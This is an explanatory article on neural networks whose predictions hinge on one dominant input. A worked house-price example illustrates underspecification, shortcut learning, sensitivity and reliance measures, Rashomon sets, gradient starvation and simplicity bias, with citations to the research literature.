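# Neural networks that depend on a single dominant input, and their unreliable or extreme predictions

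## Models, inputs and a small worked example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples with known outcomes, such as past house sales or X-ray images with a diagnosis. The function can then make predictions for new cases. The quantities that go into the function are its inputs, or features. An input may be one measured quantity, like floor area or blood pressure, or one recognisable property of the data, like grass in the background of a photograph.

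A neural network may take thousands of inputs but produce an output that depends almost entirely on one of them, its dominant input. Its predictions are usually good while that input behaves as it did in the training examples. They can become absurd when the input is wrong or missing, far outside its training range, or no longer associated with the outcome. The usual check before a network is used often fails to reveal this problem, and an example with only two inputs shows why.

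In this invented example, a network has to predict the price of homes in one town from two inputs, the floor area and the number of rooms. The homes have floor areas of 50, 75, 100, 125, 150, 175 or 200 square metres, and each size is equally common. Every home has exactly one room per 25 square metres, so the smallest have two rooms and the largest eight. Every home sells for 3 thousand per square metre, so prices, all given in thousands, range from 150 to 600.

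### What a network computes and what training minimises

The building block of a network is the unit, or neuron. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

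The weights and biases are the adjustable numbers. For the activation function σ, modern networks mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and its variants, according to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026). The ReLU outputs its input when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A smoother relative, the GELU, has become standard in transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models.

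A unit with weight 1 on area, weight 0 on rooms and a bias of −150 outputs 0 for every home up to 150 square metres, 25 for a home of 175 and 50 for one of 200. If a network adds some multiple of this output to its prediction, its predicted price per extra square metre changes at 150. Each ReLU unit can put such a bend into the function, and between the bends the function is flat, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Petersen and Zech prove that every ReLU network is a continuous function with finitely many flat pieces, and that every such function can be represented exactly by a ReLU network.

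In the common feedforward design, units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. To predict a number, such as a price, the last layer usually computes a weighted sum with no activation function. To choose between classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the network computes one score per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities.

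Training finds good values for the weights and biases by minimising the average loss over the examples. The loss function measures how far one prediction is from the known outcome; for prices it is often the square of the difference. If a half-trained network predicts 2 × area, it gives 200 for a home of 100 square metres whose price is 300. The squared error is 10,000, and the average over the seven sizes is 18,125. The standard procedure, gradient descent, computes how this average would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the step many times. Information about the housing market enters this calculation only through the average loss, so training doesn't take into account why area should matter to a buyer or whether the clerk who records it is careful.

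### Three models with no error

Consider three finished models:

- Model A predicts 3 × area.
- Model B predicts 1.5 × area + 37.5 × rooms.
- Model C predicts 75 × rooms.

In this town the number of rooms is always the area divided by 25, so 37.5 × rooms equals 1.5 × area, and 75 × rooms equals 3 × area. All three models therefore predict 3 × area, which is the price, on every training home, and their average loss is zero.

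A ReLU network with two units in its middle layer can represent each of them. Let the first unit have weight 1 on area and the second weight 1 on rooms, with every other weight and bias at zero. Areas and room counts are never negative, so the ReLU passes them on unchanged, and the last layer receives the area and the room count as they came in. Output weights of 3 and 0 then give model A, 1.5 and 37.5 give B, and 0 and 75 give C. (For inputs that can be negative, Petersen and Zech use a pair of units, since x always equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).)

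A model with weight w₁ on area and w₂ on rooms is right for every home in town whenever 25w₁ + w₂ = 75, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. The seven sizes of home give seven equations, but each is a multiple of the same one, so together they don't determine the two weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the same comparison with an underdetermined system of linear equations to explain what they call underspecification, where a training procedure could return many different models that all score equally well. Once gradient descent reaches such a pair of weights, it stays there, because the error is zero and no small change in the weights can lower the loss.

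### What a held-out test measures

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers don't rely on training error alone. The standard safeguard is to train the network on a random part of the data and test it on the rest. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

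Testing on held-out examples is a good way to detect memorising, because a network that has merely stored its training examples does badly on new ones. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. Petersen and Zech define a network's risk, which the held-out score estimates, as its expected loss on new cases from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good held-out score as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from that distribution.

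In the town, a held-out test might use a random fifth of the sales. Those homes also have one room per 25 square metres, so A, B and C predict all their prices perfectly, and a million further sales would not change the result. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for data with random noise. The proof compares two candidate laws that differ by a typical amount ε in the region covered by the training data, which consist of n examples with noise of size σ. For any test that uses those examples to decide which law is true, the probability of a correct answer is at most Φ(ε√n / 2σ) under at least one of the laws, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (repeated held-out testing on different splits). In the town, "price follows area" and "price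 follows rooms" give identical prices, so ε is zero and the bound is one half, the same as a coin toss. In one of the paper's experiments, two networks with the same training error still differed about 520-fold in error outside the training region.

Real data are seldom so tidy, which helps to distinguish the models. A single home of 100 square metres with five rooms, sold for 300, would favour A, which predicts 300, over B, which predicts 337.5, and C, which predicts 375. If prices were noisy, it would take more than one such home, and the number would depend on the same ratio of gap to noise as in the formula. Large real data sets contain cases where the inputs vary separately, but D'Amour and colleagues found that these were often not enough to single out one model. They trained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only incidental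 choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. Scores on held-out data stayed practically the same, but scores on stress tests, which use specially designed or altered data, varied between runs. The team found evidence of underspecification in all of these applications.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Not every shift does harm. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes two types. In a subpopulation shift, the mix of outcomes changes. For example, if the town starts to build mostly large homes, A, B and C all still predict prices exactly. In a mechanism shift, the inputs that accompany a given outcome change. Suppose builders in the next town prefer open plans,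 so that a home of 100 square metres has three rooms there and still sells for 300. Model A predicts 300, B 262.5 and C 225. The first town's data could not have determined which of these answers training would produce. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that training measures error only on data of the original kind, so it leaves performance on shifted data undetermined.

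In the open-plan town, the room count is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly describes them as spurious rules that hold in the training distribution but break down in the real world. The word can also mean the input that such a rule relies on, which predicts the outcome in the training data through a link that fails elsewhere.

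Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, it did no better than random guessing, so it had been sorting the pictures by position. The original pictures could be sorted by at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A person would use shape, but no test on similar pictures can show which rule a network follows. Three of the same researchers add in *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient, that position and shape are equally valid solutions to the training problem as posed, so there is no reason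 to expect a network to prefer shape.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on images from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the image. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the network could make a reasonably good guess from the hospital alone.

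These cases differ somewhat from the house prices, where the room count gives model C no advantage over A in the town. Sometimes a model that uses a shortcut scores better than any model that does not. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks may reflect a doctor's judgement that the image alone does not, so a network has to use them to get the best held-out score, even though they would be absent if the network were part of the diagnosis.

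### An area in the wrong unit

A home in the first town has an area of 100 square metres and four rooms, and is worth 300. The clerk enters the area in square feet, so the network receives the inputs 1,076 and 4. The table gives each model's prediction for the correct entry, for this error, and for a second error in which the area is right but someone types 40 rooms instead of 4.

| Model | Correct entry (100, 4) | Area in square feet (1,076, 4) | Rooms mistyped (100, 40) |
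|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × area | 300 | 3,228 | 300 |
| B: 1.5 × area + 37.5 × rooms | 300 | 1,764 | 1,650 |
| C: 75 × rooms | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

The recorded area is too large by 976, and each model multiplies that excess by its own weight on area. This adds 2,928 to A's prediction, 1,464 to B's and nothing to C's. The three models performed identically in training and would have done so in any held-out test from the town, but this one bad entry puts the predictions of A and C almost 3 million apart.

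A's use of a single input does not fully explain its failure, because Model C depends just as completely on one input and is the only one of the three to value the home correctly. C is right because the clerk's error fell on the other input; with 40 rooms it is the worst of the three. A was not relying on a shortcut, since price in this town does follow floor area and still did on the day of the valuation, but the number in the area field was no longer the area in square metres.

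Model B, which uses both inputs, is wrong in both cases, each time by half as much as the model that depends entirely on the faulty input. Whether that is better depends on which input errors are likely and how much harm they do. Predictions of 1,764 and 3,228 are both useless to a buyer of a home worth 300. All three models also extend their straight lines to an area more than five times the largest in the training data, whereas another ReLU network that fits the training data perfectly could change slope beyond 200 square metres and give a different prediction.

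## What it means for one input to dominate

In the worked example's town, floor area determines every prediction of model A, and room count determines every prediction of model C. Model B has no dominant input. This is easy to see from the formulas because each model has only two weights. A large network may have millions, and each input affects the output through many of them, so researchers measure an input's importance by changing it or by calculating what a change would do. Four common measures give the same answer for A and C but different answers for other models, and these differences help define dominance.

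### Sensitivity and the choice of units

The sensitivity of an output to an input is how much the output changes when only that input changes. For very small changes, it is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Model A has a derivative of 3 for area and 0 for rooms, and model C has 0 and 75. Derivatives for inputs in different units are not directly comparable. Model B's derivative is 1.5 for area and 37.5 for rooms, which is 25 times as large, but one more room is a far bigger change to a home than one more square metre. If the clerk recorded areas in hectares, B's derivative for area would be 15,000, far larger than its derivative for rooms, although its predictions would be the same.

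The usual remedy is to multiply each derivative by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average. In the town, the standard deviation is 50 for area and 2 for rooms. Model B then scores 1.5 × 50 = 75 for area and 37.5 × 2 = 75 for rooms, so the two inputs matter equally. Model A scores 150 for area and 0 for rooms, and model C scores 0 for area and 150 for rooms.

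These three models are straight lines, so their derivatives are the same for every home. In most networks the derivative differs from case to case, and an analyst has to summarise it over a data set. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025) describe three summaries in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*: the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. The mean can be zero for an input that raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. All three can hide an input that matters in only a few cases. Suppose one input has a derivative of 10 in one case out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, while another has a derivative of 1 throughout. Both have a root mean square of 1, but the first has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 10, while the second has a mean and maximum of 1. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a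 family of averages, from the mean of the absolute derivatives up to the maximum.

### Shares of the output's variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the variance of a model's output Y comes from each input. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the two standard versions:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E(Var[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

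Here X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. The first-order index is the share of the variance that disappears, on average, once someone knows Xᵢ. The total index is the share that remains when someone knows X₋ᵢ.

Suppose area and rooms vary independently, so any of the seven areas can occur with any of the seven room counts. The variance of B's output is then 1.5² × 2,500 + 37.5² × 4 = 5,625 + 5,625, so each input has an index of 0.5. In model A, area has an index of 1 and rooms has an index of 0, while in model C, area has an index of 0 and rooms has an index of 1. First-order and total indices are equal here because the effect of one input never depends on the value of the other. For straight-line models with independent inputs, an input's first-order index is also the R² of a regression on that input alone, as Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) note in *The many Shapley values for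 explainable artificial intelligence*.

The same formulas give very different values on the town's real homes. Either input alone determines the prediction of all three models, so the first-order index is 1 for both area and rooms. Once one input is known, the other adds no information, so both total indices are 0. These values are the same for A, B and C, so they reflect the homes and can't be used to distinguish the models.

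To find out what a model depends on, an analyst therefore has to vary its inputs independently, even though this means running the model on homes outside the training range, such as those of 200 square metres with two rooms. An input dominates a model when its first-order index, calculated in this way, is close to 1. The total index of every other input must then be close to 0, because the shares of all single inputs and their combinations add up to 1 when the inputs are independent.

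Sobol indices take many evaluations of the model. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used 65,536 sample points for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. The two researchers judge the method practically impossible for the large networks used in computer vision. Derivatives take much less computation and can at least rule inputs out. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) explains that the average squared derivative of an input, multiplied by a constant that depends on the input's distribution, sets an upper limit on the share of the variance measured by its total index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes using this limit to screen out unimportant inputs with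 little computation.

### Reliance

Sensitivity and Sobol indices measure only changes in the output. Reliance measures how much a model's error grows when the information in one input is destroyed, so it also depends on the true outcome. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it by switching values between cases. For a home, this means replacing its area with that of another home drawn at random while keeping its price and room count. The average loss after many such switches is e_switch, and the ordinary average loss is e_orig. Model reliance is the ratio e_switch / e_orig, so a value of 1 means no reliance and a value of 2 means the loss doubles.

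The ratio is undefined for A, B and C because their ordinary loss is zero, but Fisher and colleagues also give a difference form, e_switch − e_orig, which is defined for all three. When A receives the area a′ instead of a, its error is 3(a′ − a). For two homes drawn at random, (a′ − a)² averages twice the variance of area, or 5,000, so A's mean squared error rises from 0 to 9 × 5,000 = 45,000. Its typical error is then about 212 thousand, in a town where the average home costs 375 thousand. The mean squared error rises by 1.5² × 5,000 = 11,250 for B and stays at 0 for C.

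Each cell of the table gives the value for area and then the value for rooms.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3; 0 | 1.5; 37.5 | 0; 75 |
| Derivative × standard deviation | 150; 0 | 75; 75 | 0; 150 |
| Sobol indices (first-order and total), inputs varied separately | 1; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0; 1 |
| First-order Sobol index, real homes | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Total Sobol index, real homes | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
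| Reliance (difference form) | 45,000; 0 | 11,250; 11,250 | 0; 45,000 |

B's weight on area is half of A's, but its reliance on area is a quarter of A's because the loss squares the errors. Reliance scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total.

Reliance can also be zero for an input that does affect the output. A badly trained model might predict a house's price as 3 × area plus ten times the last digit of the house number. The digit has nothing to do with the price, so shuffling it leaves the average error unchanged, but its Sobol index is still about 0.035. Dominance depends on how much an input affects the output, so an analyst who measures only reliance could miss an input that changes the predictions without improving them.

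### Equally good models with different dominant inputs

All four measures describe one finished model, whereas Fisher and colleagues studied what holds for every good model of the same data. They choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds that of the reference by at most ε. They call this a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input within the set.

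If the lowest value is large, every good model has to rely on the input. If the highest value is small, no good model relies on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. In the town, a model with weight w on area and 75 − 25w on rooms fits perfectly, and its reliance on area is 5,000w². If neither weight may be negative, w lies between 0 and 3, and the range runs from 0 to 45,000. The range for rooms is the same. A model can therefore fit the data without depending on area, so area's dominance in A is a property of A. The range also depends on the class of models. If negative weights are allowed, the model 6 × area − 75 × rooms also fits the town perfectly, with a reliance on area of 180,000, and the range has no upper limit.

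Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't examine the model itself, so they studied the models in a flexible class that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This inference assumes that at least one of the models they studied relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does.

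Researchers usually can't list every good neural network for a task, so they train many and compare them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. On a data set of handwritten digits, every pool's average accuracy was between 95.4% and 95.9%. The team used four attribution methods, which score each input's part in a prediction, to compare the top-ranked inputs of pairs of near-best networks that gave the same answer for the same case. Networks of similar accuracy often had different top inputs. On the three data sets in table form, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. The team cautions that different attribution scores do not prove that the networks work differently inside.

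The variation may be less chaotic than this suggests. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 very small networks on each of three data sets. The equally accurate networks fell into two or three groups whose members ranked the inputs similarly. However, two ways of calculating importance grouped the networks quite differently, with agreement of at most 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the comparison to sets that mix neural networks with other kinds of model. On one of its tasks, the importance scores agreed across all the good models, which was unusual among the tasks.

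Decision trees are easier to enumerate, and they show that a single model can be misleading about which inputs matter most. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks inputs by the effect of leaving each one out, first using only the best tree and then using at least 10,000 near-best trees. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71 for a diabetes data set but −0.22 for a banking one, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation for the banking data to 0.64.

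An input may be important to every good model only because other useful inputs weren't measured. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) studied loan repayment data from the credit-scoring company FICO. One input, an external risk score that banks often pay for, was important to every near-best decision tree. But the data lacked other likely predictors, such as income. The team calculated that, for the score to become replaceable, models only had to reach an error rate of 32% within groups defined by such an unmeasured input. The best existing model had an error rate of 29%. They concluded that other inputs could easily replace the score.

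These results limit what an explanation of one network can establish. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of good models. That member is the one that matters to someone about to use the network, but a finding that one input dominates may not hold after the network is retrained.

### The model, the data and the world

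The dominant input need not be the most predictive one. In the town, area and rooms predict the price equally well, yet A ignores rooms and C ignores area. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives a similar example, where a data set records height in both centimetres and inches and a model learns from only one of them. Whether it matters more which inputs a model uses or which inputs are predictive depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes that a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease has no interest in the particular model that happened to be trained. A bank about to use a model needs to know which inputs that model uses, because the model's errors will come from them.

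Removing an input and retraining also tests the data, by showing how well a network can predict from the remaining inputs. Miao and Matveev retrained their diabetes network on glucose, body mass index, age and insulin alone, and it scored about 80% on the test set, close to the 82.5% it reached with all eight inputs. Trained on the other four, it scored about 69%. The first four inputs evidently contain most of the useful information. But Fisher and colleagues point out that such a comparison involves two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on an input. In the town example, retraining without area would produce model C with no loss of accuracy, even though model A depends completely on area.

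Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these meanings by asking when an input is irrelevant. An input is irrelevant to a function if changing it never changes the output. It is irrelevant to prediction if the best possible model without it predicts as well as the best model with it. By the second standard, area and room count are each irrelevant in the town, although a model needs at least one of them.

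Causal relevance is a separate property. An input is causally relevant if deliberately setting it to a different value would change the outcome. If buyers pay only for area, an owner who knocks down a wall and turns four rooms into three lowers model C's prediction but not the price, so the room count is not causally relevant to the price. Raskutti and colleagues prove that an association with the outcome implies a causal effect when the input is assigned at random, as in a clinical trial, and two further technical conditions hold. Nobody assigns room counts to homes at random, and the inputs in most networks' training data are not randomly assigned either.

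Dominance also differs from vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberately chosen changes to the input make a network give a wrong answer. Such an attack can succeed without a dominant input by slightly changing thousands of pixels. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 independent inputs, each with weight 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each input accounts for one ten-thousandth of the output's variance. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the output by 100, or one standard deviation. Model A depends on a single input, but shifting that input by 0.01 square metres changes its prediction by only 0.03 thousand.

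### Duplicates, joint effects and flat regions

A dominant input can be hard to identify when another input is nearly identical to it. Iooss and Prieur analyse a model whose output is X₁, when the data also contain an unused input X₂ whose correlation with X₁ is ρ. If the inputs keep this correlation, X₁ has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 1 − ρ², and the corresponding values for X₂ are ρ² and 0. With ρ = 0.99, the total index of X₁ is only 0.02, although the model uses nothing else, and the unused X₂ has a first-order index of 0.98. Shapley effects, which divide the variance fairly among correlated inputs, are about 0.51 for X₁ and 0.49 for X₂, which describes the data reasonably well but obscures the model's dependence on X₁ alone.

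Varying the inputs separately solves this problem but not a related one, in which a model spreads its weight over several copies of the same input. If a data set contained ten copies of the floor area and a model gave each a weight of 0.3, its reliance on any one copy would be only 450. Shuffling all ten together would raise the error by 45,000, as in model A. Fisher and colleagues' definition covers this case, since the "input" they switch can be a group. Whether such a model has a dominant input depends on the kind of error expected. A typing mistake in one copy has little effect, but a faulty measurement that feeds all ten does as much harm as it would in model A.

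Some inputs matter only in combination. Raskutti and colleagues use two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, so each coin has a first-order index of 0. But once one coin is known, the other determines the outcome, so each has a total index of 1. Shuffling either coin makes a perfect model wrong half the time. Neither coin dominates, so a high total index is not enough to establish dominance. An input with a low first-order index can still matter. In the model X₁ + X₂X₃, with independent inputs that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, X₂ has a first-order index of 0, but its interaction with X₃ accounts for half of the output's variance.

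The effect of an input can also level off. Suppose a network predicts 3 × area up to 160 square metres and 480 for anything larger. For a home of 200 square metres, the derivative is zero for both inputs. Area still has a first-order index of 1, and if the clerk types 100 instead of 200, the prediction falls from 480 to 300. Raskutti and colleagues state the general rule that an input a function never uses has a zero derivative everywhere, but a zero derivative at one point does not show that the function ignores the input, even near that point.

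Networks that output probabilities often have this problem. In a two-class network, a difference of 10 between the class scores becomes a probability of 99.995%, and a small further change in the scores barely changes that probability. If one input produced the whole difference, the derivative of the probability with respect to that input is close to zero, even though the input has made the network almost certain. The derivative of the score difference does not shrink in this way.

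## Why training settles on one input

In the worked example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the town's prices perfectly, but a training run ends at only one of them. For a linear model, it is easy to calculate which one. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the average of error × input. Every home has 25 square metres per room, so each step moves the weight on area 25 times as far as the weight on rooms. If both weights start at zero, training ends at

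price = 2.995 × area + 0.12 × rooms

which is almost model A. If the clerk records areas in hectares, each step moves the weight on rooms 400 times as far as the weight on area, and training ends almost exactly at model C. If an analyst first divides each input by its standard deviation, the two weights move together and the result is model B. The homes and prices are the same in all three runs, and only the units differ.

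Both weights learn from the same error, so an input that removes it quickly leaves little for the other to learn from.

### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Consider a logistic model, the simplest classifier of this kind, with two inputs. The class y is either +1 or −1. The first input is always 3y and the second is always y, so either one is enough to classify every case. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its margin m is the score times y, which is positive when the model favours the right class:

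m = 3w₁ + w₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the negative derivative of the loss:

−∂loss/∂w₁ = 3q

−∂loss/∂w₂ = q

Here q = 1 − p is the probability the model still gives to the wrong class. Both derivatives contain q, so anything that reduces q slows the change in both weights.

Both weights start at zero, so q starts at 0.5. By the time the margin reaches 5, w₁ is 1.5, w₂ is 0.5 and q is 0.0067, so each training step is about 1/75 the size of the first. The first input supplies 4.5 of the margin and the second only 0.5. Without the first input in the data, the same amount of training would have raised w₂ to 2.6. Further training hardly helps, because the margin takes about 145 times as long to reach 10 as it took to reach 5, and the first input still supplies nine tenths of it. If the first input later points to the wrong class, the model at margin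 5 gives that class a probability of 98%, even though the second input still points to the right one.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied a simplified network and two features that differ in frequency. Every example of a class contains the first feature, only some contain the second, and neither occurs in the other class. Suppose a tenth of the examples contain the second feature, and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example. They proved that the network is then at most 72% confident about a case with only the second feature, even though that feature identifies the class perfectly.

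They also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. A standard network classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed the animals' shapes, but the network had learned to sort them by brightness. The team attributes this to brightness being present in every picture, while details such as whiskers were much rarer. Brightness is also a simple property that affects every pixel, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from frequency alone.

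Two years later, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) showed that a small change in the data can produce this result. The researchers trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Its training loss was almost zero and its confidence was high, although the boundary ran very close to the points. Spectral decoupling, the team's name for a penalty on large outputs, restored the curved boundary, while longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of limiting overfitting did not.

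The paper's theorem covers only very wide networks with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem does not state that this response falls to zero.

### Simplicity bias

In the logistic example, a single cut-off on either input is enough to classify. Other inputs need a more complicated rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks avoid such inputs. They measured an input's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that input alone.

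One artificial data set had 50 inputs, each of which predicted the class perfectly on its own. On the first input, all positive cases lay above zero and all negative cases below, so one cut separated them. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, which took four cuts to separate. A second data set combined one five-band input with 49 seven-band inputs. A third used images of a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck.

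The team tested how much a trained network relied on particular inputs by randomising them and scoring how well the network still ranked positive cases above negative ones. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the two artificial data sets, randomising the simple input reduced the score to 0.5, while randomising all the complex inputs left it at 1.0. The same happened with 249 complex inputs and one simple one. In the picture data, four well-known image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph.

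The networks could learn the complex inputs. When the researchers removed the simple input from the artificial data, networks trained on the same number of cases reached 100% accuracy. One of the image networks reached 95.4% accuracy using the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that no rule based on the simple input alone could be right in more than 95% of cases, while each seven-band input was still enough to classify every case correctly. Networks of six sizes scored about 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple input was randomised. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. In this experiment, the preference for a simple input lowered accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the shortfall.

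### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one reason a network may learn one input more easily than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the class) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden features and varied each property separately.

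Predictivity was the share of cases in which a feature's sign matched the class. The team turned the features into inputs by multiplying each by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and adding the results. They could make a feature more available by amplifying it before the addition, or less available by first passing it through layers of random nonlinear units. Amplification represents both giving an input larger values and repeating it. For example, in a linear model that starts with zero weights, ten copies of an input have the same effect on training as one copy multiplied by √10.

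The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and measured how much more the network depended on the easier feature than that classifier did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the easier feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as amplified as the other, deeper networks were more biased towards it. Networks with ReLU units were more biased than linear ones.

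Making a feature larger in an image can amplify it. The team drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. The network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. They also trained networks to tell land birds from waterbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on photographs where the bird and background did not match. This may help explain why image networks so often depend on backgrounds, which cover more of the picture than the object does.

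### The neural tangent kernel

Much of the theory of availability uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one case changes the output for another. For a network f with weights θ, it is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ)

When a linear model of house prices trains on one home, the update to its area and room weights changes its prediction for another home in proportion to area × area′ + rooms × rooms′, where the primes mark the second home. For two homes of 100 square metres with four rooms each, this is 10,000 + 16, so almost all of the change comes from the area weight.

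An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across cases that the kernel only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so with a squared loss the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then when 1% of the error along the first remains, 63% of the error along the second remains.

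Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how the learned function responds when someone rescales one feature. They prove that in a linear network the response is the same for both features, whatever their availability. In a ReLU network the response is larger for the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero, in standard deviations. So if two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network is always biased towards the more available one. By the same rule, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 overtakes one with 0.9 when its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with two layers and very little spread within each class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the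 theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a reliable estimate of its size.

The linear result is compatible with the town example, where changing the units moved a linear model from A to C. Area and rooms were interchangeable in the town, so no error remained to correct for the choice of units. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, each feature had its own noise, so one linear rule was better than all others, and linear models came fairly close to it.

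*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that linear networks can also be biased when the data form clusters of unequal size. In a typical example, most waterbirds appear over water, and only a small cluster appears over land. The patterns of the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

This advantage can persist after training has finished. In a simple case with a squared loss, where the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

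w = πr / (v + πr²)

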